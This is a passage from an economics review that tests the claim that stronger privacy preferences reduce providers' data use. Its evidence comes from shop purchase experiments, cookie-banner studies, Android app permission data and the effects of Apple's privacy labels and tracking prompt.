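| Acemoglu and colleagues, two users with the same valuation | None up to a threshold, then sharing stops | Derived |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, users with different valuations | Concerned users may stop sharing, but other people's data still exposes them | Derived |
| Dimakopoulos and Sudaric | Both platforms require less data | Inferred |
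| O'Brien and Smith, competing sellers | More people choose privacy | Inferred |

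## Experiments on choosing between more and less private providers

In most of the models that support Huang and Sankar's claim, providers limit their use of personal data because users would otherwise leave. Researchers have tested whether users behave this way by offering people two sellers that ask for different amounts of data and recording which one they choose.

Some of these experiments set the same price at both sellers, which is closer to the market for free services, where neither provider charges anything. In others, the more private seller charges more. These are relevant too, because the more private provider in Huang and Sankar's model has lower quality, so its users give up some quality for privacy.

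### When privacy costs nothing extra

In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010) let 225 students in Berlin buy a DVD from either of two fictitious branches of a real retailer. The purchases were real, and the buyers' data went to the retailer and Amazon. The branches' order forms, shown side by side, both asked for a name, a postal address and an email address. The Frankfurt form also asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, and the Cologne form instead asked for a year of birth and a favourite colour.

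When prices were equal, 17 people bought from Cologne, the more private shop, and 15 from Frankfurt. This is almost an even split, but with so few buyers, Cologne's true share could be from about 36% to 69%.

The students' answers to a questionnaire suggest a stronger response than these totals do. Of the 32 buyers, 25 said they were less willing to reveal their income than their favourite colour, and 17 of those 25 chose Cologne. The other seven buyers all chose Frankfurt. If answers and choices were unrelated, all seven would choose Frankfurt only about once in 500 times. These specific answers were therefore correlated with choices, unlike stated dissatisfaction, which Beresford and colleagues suggest may be uninformative for that reason. However, the students answered after buying, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their choices. Eight of the 25 who said they were less willing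 to reveal their income also gave it to Frankfurt, although Cologne charged the same price.

Jentzsch, Preibusch and Harasser (2012) ran a larger experiment with cinema tickets, reported in *Study on monetising privacy*. They recruited 443 students in Berlin, of whom 192 bought one or two tickets from a pair of online sellers. The students paid with their own money, with a €2 subsidy per ticket, and lost their payment if they gave false details. In some groups, one seller asked for extra information, such as a mobile phone number. In others, both sellers asked for the same information, but one used the buyer's email address for advertising. The table shows the less intrusive seller's share of ticket sales.

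| | Same price | Intrusive seller €0.50 cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers identical | 62% | Not tested |
| One seller asks for more information | 83% | 31% |
| One seller uses email addresses for advertising | 62% | 13% |

Even when the sellers were identical, one of them sold 62% of the tickets, perhaps because of its name or its place on the page. The request for extra information therefore moved about 21% of sales, not the 33% implied by assuming an even split. This is still a large response to a request for something like a phone number.

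Using email addresses for advertising had no detectable effect on buyers' choices when prices were equal. The two groups had only 73 buyers in total, so the experiment could have missed a shift of up to about 20 percentage points. But if the result is right, it counts against the claim that stronger privacy preferences make free online services use less personal data. Google and DuckDuckGo receive much the same words when somebody searches and differ mainly in what they do with them afterwards, which is the kind of difference that buyers in the experiment ignored.

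Jentzsch and colleagues also opened the ticket site to the public and to students who took part from home. Only 26 people bought anything, so the researchers counted the 139 who chose a seller and entered their details. When one seller asked for more information, 90% chose its rival at equal prices, and 42% did so when the rival cost €0.50 more. The researchers report a figure of 16% for identical sellers, but no significant difference between this and the 90%. With 72 people in the two groups, a gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

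### When privacy costs money

A small saving led most buyers to choose the less private branch. When DVDs cost €1 less at the Frankfurt branch, 39 of 42 buyers bought there and revealed their income. Of the 35 buyers who were less willing to reveal their income than their favourite colour, only three paid the extra euro to keep their income private.

Preibusch, Kübler and Beresford (2013), in *Price versus privacy*, analysed the DVD experiment further and found that the cheaper shop earned more total revenue. Its customers were strongly dissatisfied with its privacy practices, while customers of the more expensive shop were only mildly dissatisfied with its prices. The researchers found no evidence that buyers had chosen hastily, or that materialism or a desire for immediate gratification explained their choices.

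The cinema experiment produced a less one-sided result. Almost a third of tickets came from the seller that asked for less information when it charged €0.50 more. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published the study and overstated this finding. It announced in *Privacy-a fundamental right-between economics and practice* that up to 83% of participants paid a premium for privacy. The 83% comes from the group in which both sellers charged the same price, so nobody in it paid a premium. The shares that did pay one were 31% and 13%.

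People seem more willing to pay for privacy when someone has judged the sellers' practices for them. Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, built a shopping search engine that rated online shops by their privacy policies and showed each rating as a row of up to four green boxes. They collected complete results from 48 people, in three groups of 16. One group saw the privacy ratings, another saw the same boxes but was told they measured accessibility for people with poor sight, and the third saw no boxes.

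Each participant used a credit card to buy a pack of batteries and a sex toy, which the researchers chose as a purchase people would want to keep private. Each item cost about $15. The researchers paid participants a fixed $45 and let them keep whatever they did not spend, so participants kept less money if they chose a more expensive shop.

| Share buying from a shop with green boxes | Batteries | Sex toy |
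|---|---|---|
| Boxes show privacy | 79% | 67% |
| Boxes show accessibility | 25% | 28% |
| No boxes shown | 11% | 16% |

The group that saw boxes showing privacy ratings paid about 60 cents more per product, or roughly 4% of the price, than the group that saw no boxes. Boxes that meant something else had little effect, so people were responding to the privacy information and not just to an attractive symbol.

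Tsai and colleagues' experiment is the most encouraging of the shop experiments for a privacy-friendly provider, but its design favoured that result. They screened out people who saw little privacy risk in online shopping. The cheapest shop also came first in the list, so some people in the other groups may have clicked on it to finish quickly rather than to save money. Because the best-rated shops always cost more than the cheapest one, the experiment cannot show how many people would choose privacy at equal prices.

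Participants also seemed willing to pay only a little extra for privacy. The best-rated shops charged about 60 cents extra for the batteries and about $1.30 extra for the sex toy. Participants worried more about their privacy when buying the toy, but they were no more likely to choose a rated shop for it. Tsai and colleagues suggest that participants may have been willing to pay around 50 cents for better privacy but not much more than a dollar.

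### What people want in return for their data

In *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, Lin (2021) distinguished two reasons for withholding data. People have an intrinsic preference for privacy if they dislike being known about, whatever the consequences. They have an instrumental preference if they expect sharing the information to leave them worse off. For example, a careless driver might avoid a device that reports to an insurer.

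Lin's final sample contained 2,583 Americans. They answered a survey about smartwatches and themselves. Lin asked only afterwards whether they would share each answer with a smartwatch company. Some people got nothing for sharing. For others, each shared answer raised their chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point, an increase worth about 33 cents on average.

Without payment, 36% of people shared their income, and 56% did when paid around 33 cents. The remaining 44% would want more. The average intrinsic value people placed on a piece of information ranged from $0.14 to $2.37, depending on what it was. The 5% who cared most valued each piece at a minimum of between $2.19 and $5.08, again depending on the information.

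A low average can therefore hide a minority with strong preferences, which could support a small private provider without giving a large one much reason to change. Huang and Sankar's model has no such minority because everyone in it has the same privacy valuation t.

To measure instrumental preferences, Lin told another group that the company would pay more to people whose answers showed a high income and an intention to buy a digital device than to everyone else. Lin explained the rule in plain language, and people's choices broadly matched what they stood to gain or lose.

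This means t may not be fixed, since part of a person's privacy valuation depends on what providers do with data. If providers began using data to charge some customers more, those customers would have a new reason to withhold it. A survey might then show that privacy concern and data use had risen together, even if data use would have risen more without the concern.

### Small rewards and extra clicks

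In 2014, a project at MIT encouraged undergraduates to experiment with Bitcoin. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) examines how these students chose a digital wallet, the software that holds the currency. The wallets appeared in random order, and the order affected which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Small incentives also sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy.

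Telling students more about the privacy trade-offs did not make them act more consistently with their stated preferences, but reassuring, irrelevant information made them more willing to give up data. A provider facing more worried users might therefore find it cheaper to reassure them than to take less data. Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people generally seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy".

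For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited people in the United States to install a browser extension that replaced websites' cookie banners with its own and, where possible, enforced the user's choice. Participants first visited websites the researchers had picked, then browsed as usual for a week. When the banner gave equal prominence to every option, people accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% in their own browsing.

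Moving the "reject" button behind an extra click reduced rejection rates by 17.8% on the assigned sites and 9.4% in ordinary browsing. Changing the order or colour of the buttons had much smaller effects. Participants took 7.34 seconds to deal with an ordinary banner, and an extra click added at least half that time. The researchers valued time at $36 an hour, which makes the extra time worth about 4 cents. Evidently, some people who would otherwise refuse cookies don't care enough about refusing them on a single website to spend those few extra seconds. Over a week, the banners on all the websites a person visits would take about $4 worth of their time. This is one reason 62.4% of participants preferred to make a single choice in their browser.

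Some people gave up their data unintentionally. Closing the cookie banner without choosing was the second most common response in ordinary browsing. Most American websites treat this as acceptance, but 52.2% of participants wrongly believed that it rejected cookies.

People were also more willing to accept cookies from popular and familiar websites. This favours large providers over a new rival, even one with better practices. But only 30.8% of participants varied their choices from site to site when the banner design stayed the same, so a website that used cookies more sparingly would have gained little from the others.

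Unlike the shop experiments, the banner experiment concerns free services, but it tests whether people refuse data collection, not whether they switch providers. None of these experiments involved a choice between search engines or between AI assistants. Allcott and colleagues paid people to change search engines, but did not vary privacy.

### What people say about privacy

People express much more concern about privacy in surveys than these choices suggest. In the 2019 Pew survey, 79% of Americans were concerned about how companies use the data collected about them. Among the Berlin students, 95% in the DVD experiment said they were interested in the protection of their personal information, and about 93% in the cinema experiment wanted to know whether a firm protected it.

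General concern about privacy hardly predicted which seller people chose first. Jentzsch and colleagues measured this concern with a standard set of 15 questions and found that its correlation with that choice was only about 0.1. Concern did not keep people from buying, either. People who bought no ticket were no more worried about privacy than those who did, and fewer than 9% of those who bought no DVD gave privacy or lack of trust as their main reason.

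People's answers match their behaviour more closely when the questions are narrower. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users by the German firm Bitkom Research, in which 76% were annoyed by cookie banners but only 34% considered cookie settings important. The 34% is close to the share of banners that Farronato and colleagues' American participants did not accept in full. In the DVD experiment, answers to the question about income predicted choices much better than general concern did in the cinema experiment.

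Even a narrow question may overstate what people will give up for privacy. *The market for privacy* reports experiments covering four industries in which people chose between offers that differed in price and privacy. Every aspect of privacy mattered to them, even when they had to weigh it against price. Choices of this kind usually cost the participants nothing, which may be why they favored privacy more than the Berlin students did.

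### Why people do not act on their concern

Perhaps most people do not care very much about privacy, though it is easy to say that it matters. This would explain why €1 mattered more to students than keeping their monthly income private, and Lin's low averages support it. A rise in concern might then do little, because t would still be low. In Huang and Sankar's example, the high-risk provider already uses as much data as it can when t is about 0.58. If t were well below that, a modest increase would probably not change how much data the provider uses.

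People may instead care but not understand what they are giving up. Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, told participants that a statistical model would use their survey answers to set the price of a product. When the survey was less obviously related to the product, people demanded less privacy and made worse privacy choices. Tsai and colleagues' ratings also changed behaviour a great deal. If poor information is the main obstacle, stronger preferences will have little effect until people can compare providers, and better labels could reduce data use even if preferences stayed the same. But missing information can't explain why people gave the Frankfurt branch their income when the two forms lay side by side.

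The effort of choosing a more private option may matter more for services that people use every day. People who value privacy at only a few cents will not make an extra click, let alone change search engines. As t rises, more people should find the effort worthwhile, so data use would eventually fall. But a provider can also respond by adding clicks, just as the websites Vila and colleagues describe could make their policies harder to read.

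A final possibility is resignation. Someone who thinks companies already know everything about them has little reason to pay a euro to keep one fact from one shop. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, this can be a sensible response because other people's data may reveal the same fact anyway. In the DVD experiment, 11 of the 16 Cologne customers who gave a clear answer were dissatisfied with the shop's privacy practices, even though they had chosen the less intrusive shop at no extra cost. They may have felt that neither shop offered real privacy. If so, a small improvement by one provider would attract few users, but a large and believable one might attract many.

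These explanations are compatible. The equal-price results suggest that many people will avoid giving out a piece of information when the difference between providers is obvious and the more private one costs no more. Weak preferences best explain why so few of them will pay extra to do so. Poor information and friction probably matter more online, where the differences are harder to see and alternatives take more effort to use.

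### Sellers that could not respond

All of this evidence is about customers switching between providers, and no provider in these experiments could change its offer after losing customers. A computer fixed the cinema sellers' prices and data requirements, which stayed the same from the first ticket to the second. Jentzsch and colleagues' theoretical model let firms choose both prices and data requirements, but they left this out of the experiment because participants playing the firms would have collected other participants' real personal data. The DVD branches had fixed forms, and the shops in Tsai and colleagues' search engine were real businesses whose policies the researchers only rated.

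The experiments also measured how people valued privacy at one point in time, whereas Huang and Sankar's claim is about what happens when people come to value it more. Most participants were buying things, and Jentzsch and colleagues warn against applying their results to free services.

The amount of switching gives some idea of what a provider would gain by using less personal data. When a cinema seller asked for more information at the same price, its share of sales fell from 38% to 17%, a loss of about 55% of its business. In the earlier search-engine example, giving up targeting was worthwhile if at least 8% to 52% of users would otherwise leave, depending on how much revenue was at stake. A 55% loss would exceed even the highest of these thresholds. But the seller that used email addresses for advertising lost no measurable share at equal prices, so it would have had no reason to stop.

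## Comparisons across apps and websites

Unlike the sellers in the experiments, developers of phone apps can change how much data they ask for. In 2012, Google's store listed each Android app's permissions before the user installed it. Permissions give an app access to things like the user's location, contacts or text messages. Researchers could therefore count the permissions of hundreds of thousands of apps and compare the counts with the apps' prices and numbers of installations.

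### Do intrusive apps lose users?

*When Private Information Settles the Bill* (Kummer and Schulte, 2018) studied about 300,000 apps from Google's store. Among apps with similar prices and functions, demand was up to 6% lower for those that asked for privacy-sensitive permissions.

The estimate depends heavily on what the comparison holds constant. In Kummer and Schulte's 2016 draft of the same paper, apps with a sensitive permission had about 30% more installations than apps without one in the same category and with the same total number of permissions. The difference disappeared once the comparison also accounted for price, ratings, the developer's record and other features. Kummer and Schulte also followed individual apps over several months and found that an app's installations grew about 2 percentage points a month more slowly when it had a sensitive permission. Average growth was about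 15%.

Popular apps tend to have more features, which require more permissions, so a simple comparison makes it look as if people like intrusive apps. Adjusting for differences between apps probably still leaves some differences in quality, which would make the true loss of demand from intrusive permissions larger than the estimate. The 2016 draft reported a loss of up to 25%, about four times the later figure, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

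Unlike Apple's store, Google's listed an app's permissions before installation. Apps with sensitive permissions ranked lower in Google's store than in Apple's, which suggests that people were reacting to the list.

The lowest threshold in the earlier search-engine example was 8%, so if those thresholds carry over to apps, a 6% loss is too small to change a typical developer's mind. Kummer and Schulte similarly conclude that, in most contexts, a developer could not make a living from a low-priced app that protected privacy.

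The penalty varied widely between apps. It was greatest for health and education apps and close to zero for games and entertainment. Apps connected to well-known websites, such as those of banks and large retailers, had no penalty. Kummer and Schulte warn that this could keep new developers out of the market, because people will give a familiar company data that they would refuse to give an unknown one.

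Kim (2018), in *Essays on Market Competition on the Internet*, reached a similar conclusion from a model in which an entrant is worse at targeting ads than an established firm. Consumers' privacy concerns hurt the entrant more, and data on Android apps support this. Stronger privacy preferences might therefore protect a large provider from new rivals, and some evidence below suggests that providers with fewer rivals collect more data. Kim also found that people can be worse off as a group when each withholds data, whereas in Acemoglu and colleagues' model they share too much.

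### Free and paid versions of the same app

A paid app earns money that does not depend on personal data. In Kummer and Schulte's 2012 data, free apps asked for about three times as many sensitive permissions as paid ones. The lower half of the table covers 496 pairs of free and paid apps with the same developer and the same functions.

| | Free | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| All apps: average number of sensitive permissions | 1.14 | 0.37 |
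| All apps: share with at least one | 50% | 22% |
| Matched pairs: average number of sensitive permissions | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Matched pairs: share with at least one | 52% | 22% |

The free version requested a larger number of sensitive permissions in 191 pairs, and the paid version did in only one. The free version cannot need these extra permissions for its functions, because the paid version works without them. Developers probably use them to make money. This fits Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane's argument that a provider has less reason to exploit data when it can charge users. But the two versions requested the same number in the other 304 pairs, so paying often bought no extra privacy by this measure.

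Over five months, fewer than one in 1,000 apps switched between paid and free. Those that became free requested more permissions in total, but not clearly more sensitive ones.

These comparisons show that a product can collect less personal data when it has other income. They do not test Huang and Sankar's prediction that two rivals' data use depends on which of them earns more per user without personal data. A test would need to compare how much competing providers earn from subscriptions, hardware or untargeted ads, and what personal data each collects.

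### Websites that keep quiet about privacy

For *The Privacy Jungle*, Bonneau and Preibusch (2009) signed up for 45 social networks and rated them on 260 criteria. They combined the ratings into a privacy score, ranging from 0.23 for Badoo to 0.70 for Bebo and LinkedIn. The networks also differed in how much personal information they required at sign-up. On a scale where 1 means the least, the music site Last.fm scored 1 and Sonico, a general-purpose network, scored 0.

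Huang and Sankar predict that competing free providers will choose different levels of data-use risk, and these networks did differ. Their model also implies that the more intrusive provider offers the better service. But Bonneau and Preibusch found no significant relationship between a network's privacy score and its range of features, and if anything, the networks with more features had slightly better privacy. The sign-up scores alone weakly support the model's implication. The eight networks with the most features average 0.33, compared with 0.41 for the 14 with the fewest, which means they demanded slightly more data.

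The networks made little use of these differences to attract users. Only seven of the 29 general-purpose networks mentioned privacy to prospective members, while 22 advertised photo sharing. Those seven each promoted at least five other selling points as well. Their average privacy score was 0.49, compared with 0.47 for all 29, so newcomers could learn almost nothing about a network's privacy from whether it advertised privacy.

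Bonneau and Preibusch explain this silence with what they call a privacy communication game. A minority of users care deeply about privacy and may complain publicly if a network handles it badly. Most users say they care but forget about privacy when a service is attractive. A network can satisfy the minority by offering good privacy controls, but keep those controls out of sight so that most users go on sharing. The researchers cite experiments in which strong privacy assurances made people disclose less, apparently by reminding them of the risk.

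This is a problem for Huang and Sankar's model, in which each provider advertises its risk. In the privacy communication game, a website may prefer not to mention privacy even if users would believe what it said. Stronger privacy preferences could then lead websites to add settings for worried users while collecting almost as much data from everyone else. Networks with better privacy scores grew faster in early 2009, but those that advertised privacy grew more slowly. The evidence for the second pattern is weak, and neither pattern shows what caused the growth.

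CouchSurfing, Kaioo and Imbee were the only three of the 45 networks without advertising. Their privacy scores were 0.26, 0.43 and 0.46, all below the average of 0.48. CouchSurfing arranges stays in strangers' homes and Imbee was for children, so both had reasons to check who was joining. Three sites are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a service without advertising can still ask for a lot of personal information.

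Competing websites seem to differ less on privacy when they are free. Among 140 websites in five industries, competitors differed more often in how much data they collected in markets where customers paid. The sellers that collected less data also charged lower prices, the opposite of the pattern among apps. The weaker differentiation among free websites counts against Huang and Sankar's model of free services, because privacy should be one of the few ways such services can compete.

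### Do providers with fewer rivals collect more?

In *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets*, Kesler, Kummer and Schulte (2020) followed about 1.5 million apps in Google's store from October 2015 to January 2018. Google's categories can contain more than 100,000 apps, so the researchers used its lists of similar apps to divide the store into several thousand smaller markets. They measured each market's concentration by squaring every app's market share and adding the results. A market split equally among ten apps would score 0.1, and one split equally between two would score 0.5.

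About half of the apps asked for at least one of 25 sensitive permissions, and a quarter could access the user's location. Apps asked for more sensitive permissions when their market was more concentrated and when their own market share was higher. This held when the researchers followed the same apps over time, so fixed differences between apps don't explain it. Collecting more data could still have helped apps win market share.

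The relationship appeared only among free apps. This matches the street version of Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane's model, in which more competition reduces data use only if the service has to stay free.

A change that developers could not anticipate gives stronger evidence. In July 2016 Google announced eight new app categories, which made the apps in them easier to find and compare. Concentration fell in the affected markets, and the apps that Google moved into the new categories then requested fewer sensitive permissions.

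Wang (2026), in *Competition and Privacy*, studied a change in the opposite direction. Many people in China used virtual private networks (VPNs) to reach banned foreign apps such as Facebook. The government restricted VPNs in January 2017, and by March 2018 all 49 leading VPNs had disappeared from Apple's Chinese app store. Chinese chat, news and video apps therefore lost foreign rivals. Wang compared them with apps that had no major banned rivals, such as banking and weather apps, and gave more weight to those whose earlier permission requests had changed in a similar way.

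| Popularity of banned foreign apps in the category before 2017 | Extra permissions | Extra sensitive permissions |
|---|---|---|
| None ranked among the top apps | 1.8% (could be chance) | 2.3% (could be chance) |
| At least one did | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| At least two did | 5.4% | 4.4% |

Across all the affected categories, apps asked for about 3% more permissions than they otherwise would have, or roughly 31 instead of 30. The difference appeared five or six months after the announcement, when VPNs began to disappear in large numbers. Wang found no substantial change in the number of functions the apps offered, and attributes the extra permissions to developers' efforts to hold users' attention and make money from it.

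China was also tightening state control of the internet at the time, and the government may have watched some of these categories more closely than others. The effects were larger where foreign rivals had been popular, which points towards competition as the cause, but those categories could also have been the most politically sensitive.

Losing rivals made data collection grow somewhat faster, but most of the growth had other causes. In the comparison categories, the average number of permissions per app rose from about 27 before the change to 33 afterwards.

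Takeovers by large technology companies had no such effect in Affeldt and Kesler (2021), *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions*. After Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft bought app businesses between 2015 and 2019, competing apps innovated less, but their prices and sensitive permissions did not appear to change. One possible reason is that a takeover, unlike the Chinese restrictions, need not remove a popular app from the market, so competing apps may still face an equally strong rival.

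Size and concentration can also have different effects. Among the social networks Bonneau and Preibusch studied, 15 of the 22 with the most users had above-average privacy scores, compared with 8 of the other 23. Networks score higher for having privacy controls and clear policies, which a large company can more easily afford, so a large network could score well and still collect a lot of personal data.

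The app studies support one step in the reasoning behind Huang and Sankar's claim, that providers take somewhat less data when users have good alternatives. Dimakopoulos and Sudaric's model also predicts this. But the app studies examine what happens when rivals are added or removed, not when privacy valuation t changes, so they cannot show how providers would respond if users cared more about privacy.

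### Where the data goes

A permission shows which data an app can access, but not how much it collects. Wang cites reports that some well-known Chinese apps checked a user's location up to 75 times an hour, even when nobody was using them. An app that checked once a day would need the same permission.

Kesler and colleagues came closer to measuring data flows by examining third-party libraries, which are other companies' software that developers build into their apps. Many of these libraries require user data in return for their services. Apps in concentrated markets shared more data in this way, and ZEW's *Apps in Less Competitive Markets Collect More User Data* reports the same for apps with high market shares. However, the presence of a library shows that an app can send data, but not how much it sends.

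These outside companies complicate the choice between providers. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018) measures a tracking company's power by how many popular websites and apps it reaches, and counts subsidiaries together with their parent company. Suppose two weather apps contain software from the same advertising network, but one asks for fewer permissions. A user who switches to that app gives the network less data, but still gives it some. Comparing only the apps' permissions would exaggerate the difference in privacy.

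### Do providers collect less where users care more?

None of these studies changes how much people value privacy, so the closest substitute is to compare markets where users have more to lose with markets where they have less. *Understanding Privacy Policies* finds that adult websites explain their practices most clearly and report less data collection and sharing than other sites. Cloud computing firms, whose customers trust them with their files, say more about data security. The average policy meets only 39% of the guidelines the US Federal Trade Commission issued in 2012, and there is no evidence that firms updated their policies in response.

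Visitors to adult websites presumably mind exposure more than most people do, so this pattern fits the claim that stronger preferences lead to less data use. But adult websites may also depend more on subscriptions or have less use for a visitor's real name, either of which could explain the pattern. Firms' actual practices may also differ from their privacy policies, as Marotta-Wurgler's findings on outside guidelines suggest.

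Changes over time are just as hard to interpret, because data can become more valuable while preferences change. Kesler, Kummer and Schulte (2017), in *Mobile Applications and Access to Private Data*, examined 65,000 developers and followed 300,000 apps over four years. As developers gained experience, they learned to collect data more intrusively. In Huang and Sankar's model, such learning could raise α, the amount of quality that a unit of data pays for, and a higher α raises both providers' risk. Data use could therefore grow even while stronger privacy preferences limited it.

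## What happened when users were shown or could refuse data collection

Three rule changes let researchers compare apps and websites before and after users gained information or control. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Apple began requiring privacy labels in its app store in December 2020, and in April 2021 it made apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites.

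Data use could fall after such a change for three reasons. People may come to care more about privacy, which raises t. They may get better information, so their existing preferences start to affect their choices. Or a legal or technical restriction may stop providers from using some data, whatever users want.

Only the first two bear on Huang and Sankar's claim. In their model, a block on data collection works mainly through α, the amount of quality a provider can fund with each unit of data. If Apple blocks an identifier that advertisers pay for, α falls and both providers collect less data, even though t has not changed.

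### Labels in Apple's store

An Apple privacy label lists the types of data an app collects, such as contact details or location. It has separate headings for data used in tracking, data tied to the user's identity and data not tied to it. Tracking includes sharing data with advertising networks and data brokers. Developers had to fill in a label the first time they updated an app after 14 December 2020. Google's store introduced something similar only in July 2022.

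In *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, Bian, Ma and Tang (2023) used this gap to compare the iPhone and Android versions of thousands of popular American apps. The two versions offer much the same service, so a lockdown or a surge in an app's popularity should affect both. After an app's label appeared, weekly downloads of the iPhone version fell by 14% compared with the Android version, and revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases fell by 15%.

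Apps that collected the most data lost downloads, while the quarter of apps that collected the least had no detectable loss. Apps that tracked users lost roughly 10% more downloads than those that didn't. Apps lost downloads when they collected data for advertising, analytics or personalisation, but not when they collected data they needed to function. Losses were about 6 percentage points smaller for the most popular tenth of apps in each category than for the rest, probably because people found them harder to replace.

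A 14% drop is surprisingly large for a label that appears below the ratings and reviews. *The Supply and Demand For Data Privacy* (Jin, 2023), a critique of the research, points out that Apple's tracking prompt arrived during the study period and may explain part of it. Many developers find new users through ads, and the prompt made it harder to tell which ads worked. University of Hamburg's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* reports that Meta ads designed to produce purchases got 36.6% fewer clicks after the prompt. Apps that track users may rely more on such ads, which could also explain why they lost more downloads.

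But the drop began in the first weeks after an app's label appeared, and many labels appeared in December 2020, four months before the prompt. The prompt is therefore more likely to have enlarged the effect than to have created it. Developers also had some control over when their labels appeared. Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, found that developers with more intrusive apps timed their updates strategically. But when Bian and colleagues left out apps that published their labels late, their result hardly changed.

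### Did developers collect less?

Judging by their privacy labels, apps do not seem to have reduced data collection. In an average month, 0.21% of apps reduced the number of data items on their labels, while 0.57% increased it. Only 0.09% stopped reporting that they tracked users, and 0.27% started. Some of these changes may be corrections to the labels rather than changes in practice. Bian and colleagues conclude that changing data collection is costly and infrequent.

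A developer could also avoid losing users by putting false information on the label. Apple says it has not verified what developers report, according to *Lalaine* (2022). *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites a 66-week study that found likely under-reporting among developers who added a label only because an update forced them to.

Kesler, Skiera and colleagues (2024), in *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets*, checked the privacy labels of 852 apps against the records of a large advertising firm. These records show whether an app passed on the phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. About 17% of the apps in Apple's store and 33% in Google's passed it on in at least some cases, despite being labelled as not doing so. Passing it on raised their advertising revenue by an average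 of about 10% on Apple phones and 70% on Android. An app's popularity and ratings did not predict whether its label was accurate.

Earlier audits compared Apple's privacy labels with the data apps actually sent and found mismatches in 16% to 80% of apps, depending on the method and sample. Unchecked labels therefore only partly solve the lemons problem, because users still can't reliably tell which apps collect less data.

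Many people acted on the information the labels gave them, which is the first step in the reasoning behind Huang and Sankar's claim. The second step is that providers respond by collecting less data, and they did not do so in the months the study covered.

### A prompt that made refusal easy

Apple's App Tracking Transparency prompt appears once in each app that wants to track the user. Someone who refuses can still use the app, but the app cannot read the phone's advertising identifier. Before April 2021, apps could read the identifier unless the user had found the setting to turn it off.

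Most people refused to be tracked. Kraft and colleagues estimated that the trackable share of American users fell from 72.6% to 17.9%, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade publication. Analytics firms put the refusal rate at 60% to 80%. By contrast, participants in a study by Farronato and colleagues accepted all cookies 65% of the time. Tracking and cookie requests differ in wording and in what people think they are giving up, so neither set of results measures only how much people value privacy.

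Users also give up almost nothing by refusing. A person who values privacy at one cent should refuse if the app works equally well either way, so a refusal rate of 80% is compatible with a very low t. Huang and Sankar's claim depends on the provider losing users, but people who refuse tracking keep using the app. If people can refuse tracking everywhere, an app that promises not to track has less to offer them, because they can get much the same protection while using its competitors.

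Apple's tracking prompt made tracking less valuable to apps. Kesler, Skiera and colleagues estimate that advertisers pay 74% more to reach an American iPhone user whose identifier they can see. If that premium also held in 2021, tracking raised an app's advertising revenue per user by about 54% when 72.6% of users were trackable, but by only 13% when 17.9% were. If disclosing tracking on the label drove away 10% of an app's users, tracking would still raise its total advertising revenue by about 38% at the higher share, but by only about 2% at the lower one.

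| | Before the prompt | After the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Does not track | 100 | 100 |
| Tracks and says so | 138 | 102 |
| Tracks and hides it | 154 | 113 |

The figures are advertising revenue relative to an app that does not track, which is set at 100. They exclude income from purchases and the risk of getting caught. By these figures, developers had good reason to keep tracking after the labels appeared, even though they lost users by doing so. The prompt removed most of that incentive by making the data less valuable, even if users cared no more about privacy than before.

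### How developers responded to the prompt

Developers might have started charging users if they earned less from tracking. In *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization*, Kesler tested this by comparing more than 580,000 apps in Apple's store with apps in Google's. In *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) matched similar apps from the two stores over 18 months and counted the ready-made software tools inside them. The first two rows of the table come from PPC Land's account of Kesler's July 2026 revision, and the rest come from Cheyre and colleagues.

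| | Typical level | Change due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Apps with an upfront price | 8.7% | +0.07 points |
| Apps with in-app purchases | 16% | +0.10 points |
| Tools for showing ads, per app | 1.09 | −0.09 |
| Tools for selling ad space across several networks, per app | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Payment tools, per app | 0.54 | +0.01 |
| Chance of an update in a given month | 6.8% | −0.7 points |

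Developers moved only slightly from advertising towards payments. In-app purchases rose a little, but the prompt may not be the cause, because the two stores were already diverging on this measure. The number of new apps dropped sharply at first but recovered within weeks. Top-ranked apps changed their tools more than others did, and apps launched after the prompt became more likely to reach the top charts.

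Some developers found other ways to recognise people. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after Apple's new rules. The rules blocked the advertising identifier, but the average number of tracking libraries stayed about the same. Many apps still collected details that can help with fingerprinting, which means singling out a device by its characteristics.

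Kesler's revision suggests that apps also began to collect more data directly from their users. Among apps that survived until 2025, the share reporting data linked to an identified user rose from 10.4% to 24.1%. Part of this rise reflects the spread of labels, which only a minority of apps had in 2021 and about 85% had by 2025. If 37% had labels at the start, the share of labelled apps reporting linked data would not have risen. Comparing older and newer apps provides stronger evidence. Apps launched after the prompt report linked data, particularly names and email addresses, at higher rates than older apps, which more often report data that is not linked to a person. An email address can identify the same person in many services, and Apple's prompt does not stop an app from asking for one.

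The response also varied by type of app. In *A Dollar for Your Data*, Hueller, Novelli and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 health and fitness apps. After the prompt, the apps that had exchanged the most data with other services reduced their connections to those services, compared with their Android counterparts. The reductions were larger among apps that tracked heavily and those available on only one platform. Data use did fall, but Hueller and colleagues attribute this to the data's lower commercial value (a lower α in Huang and Sankar's terms).

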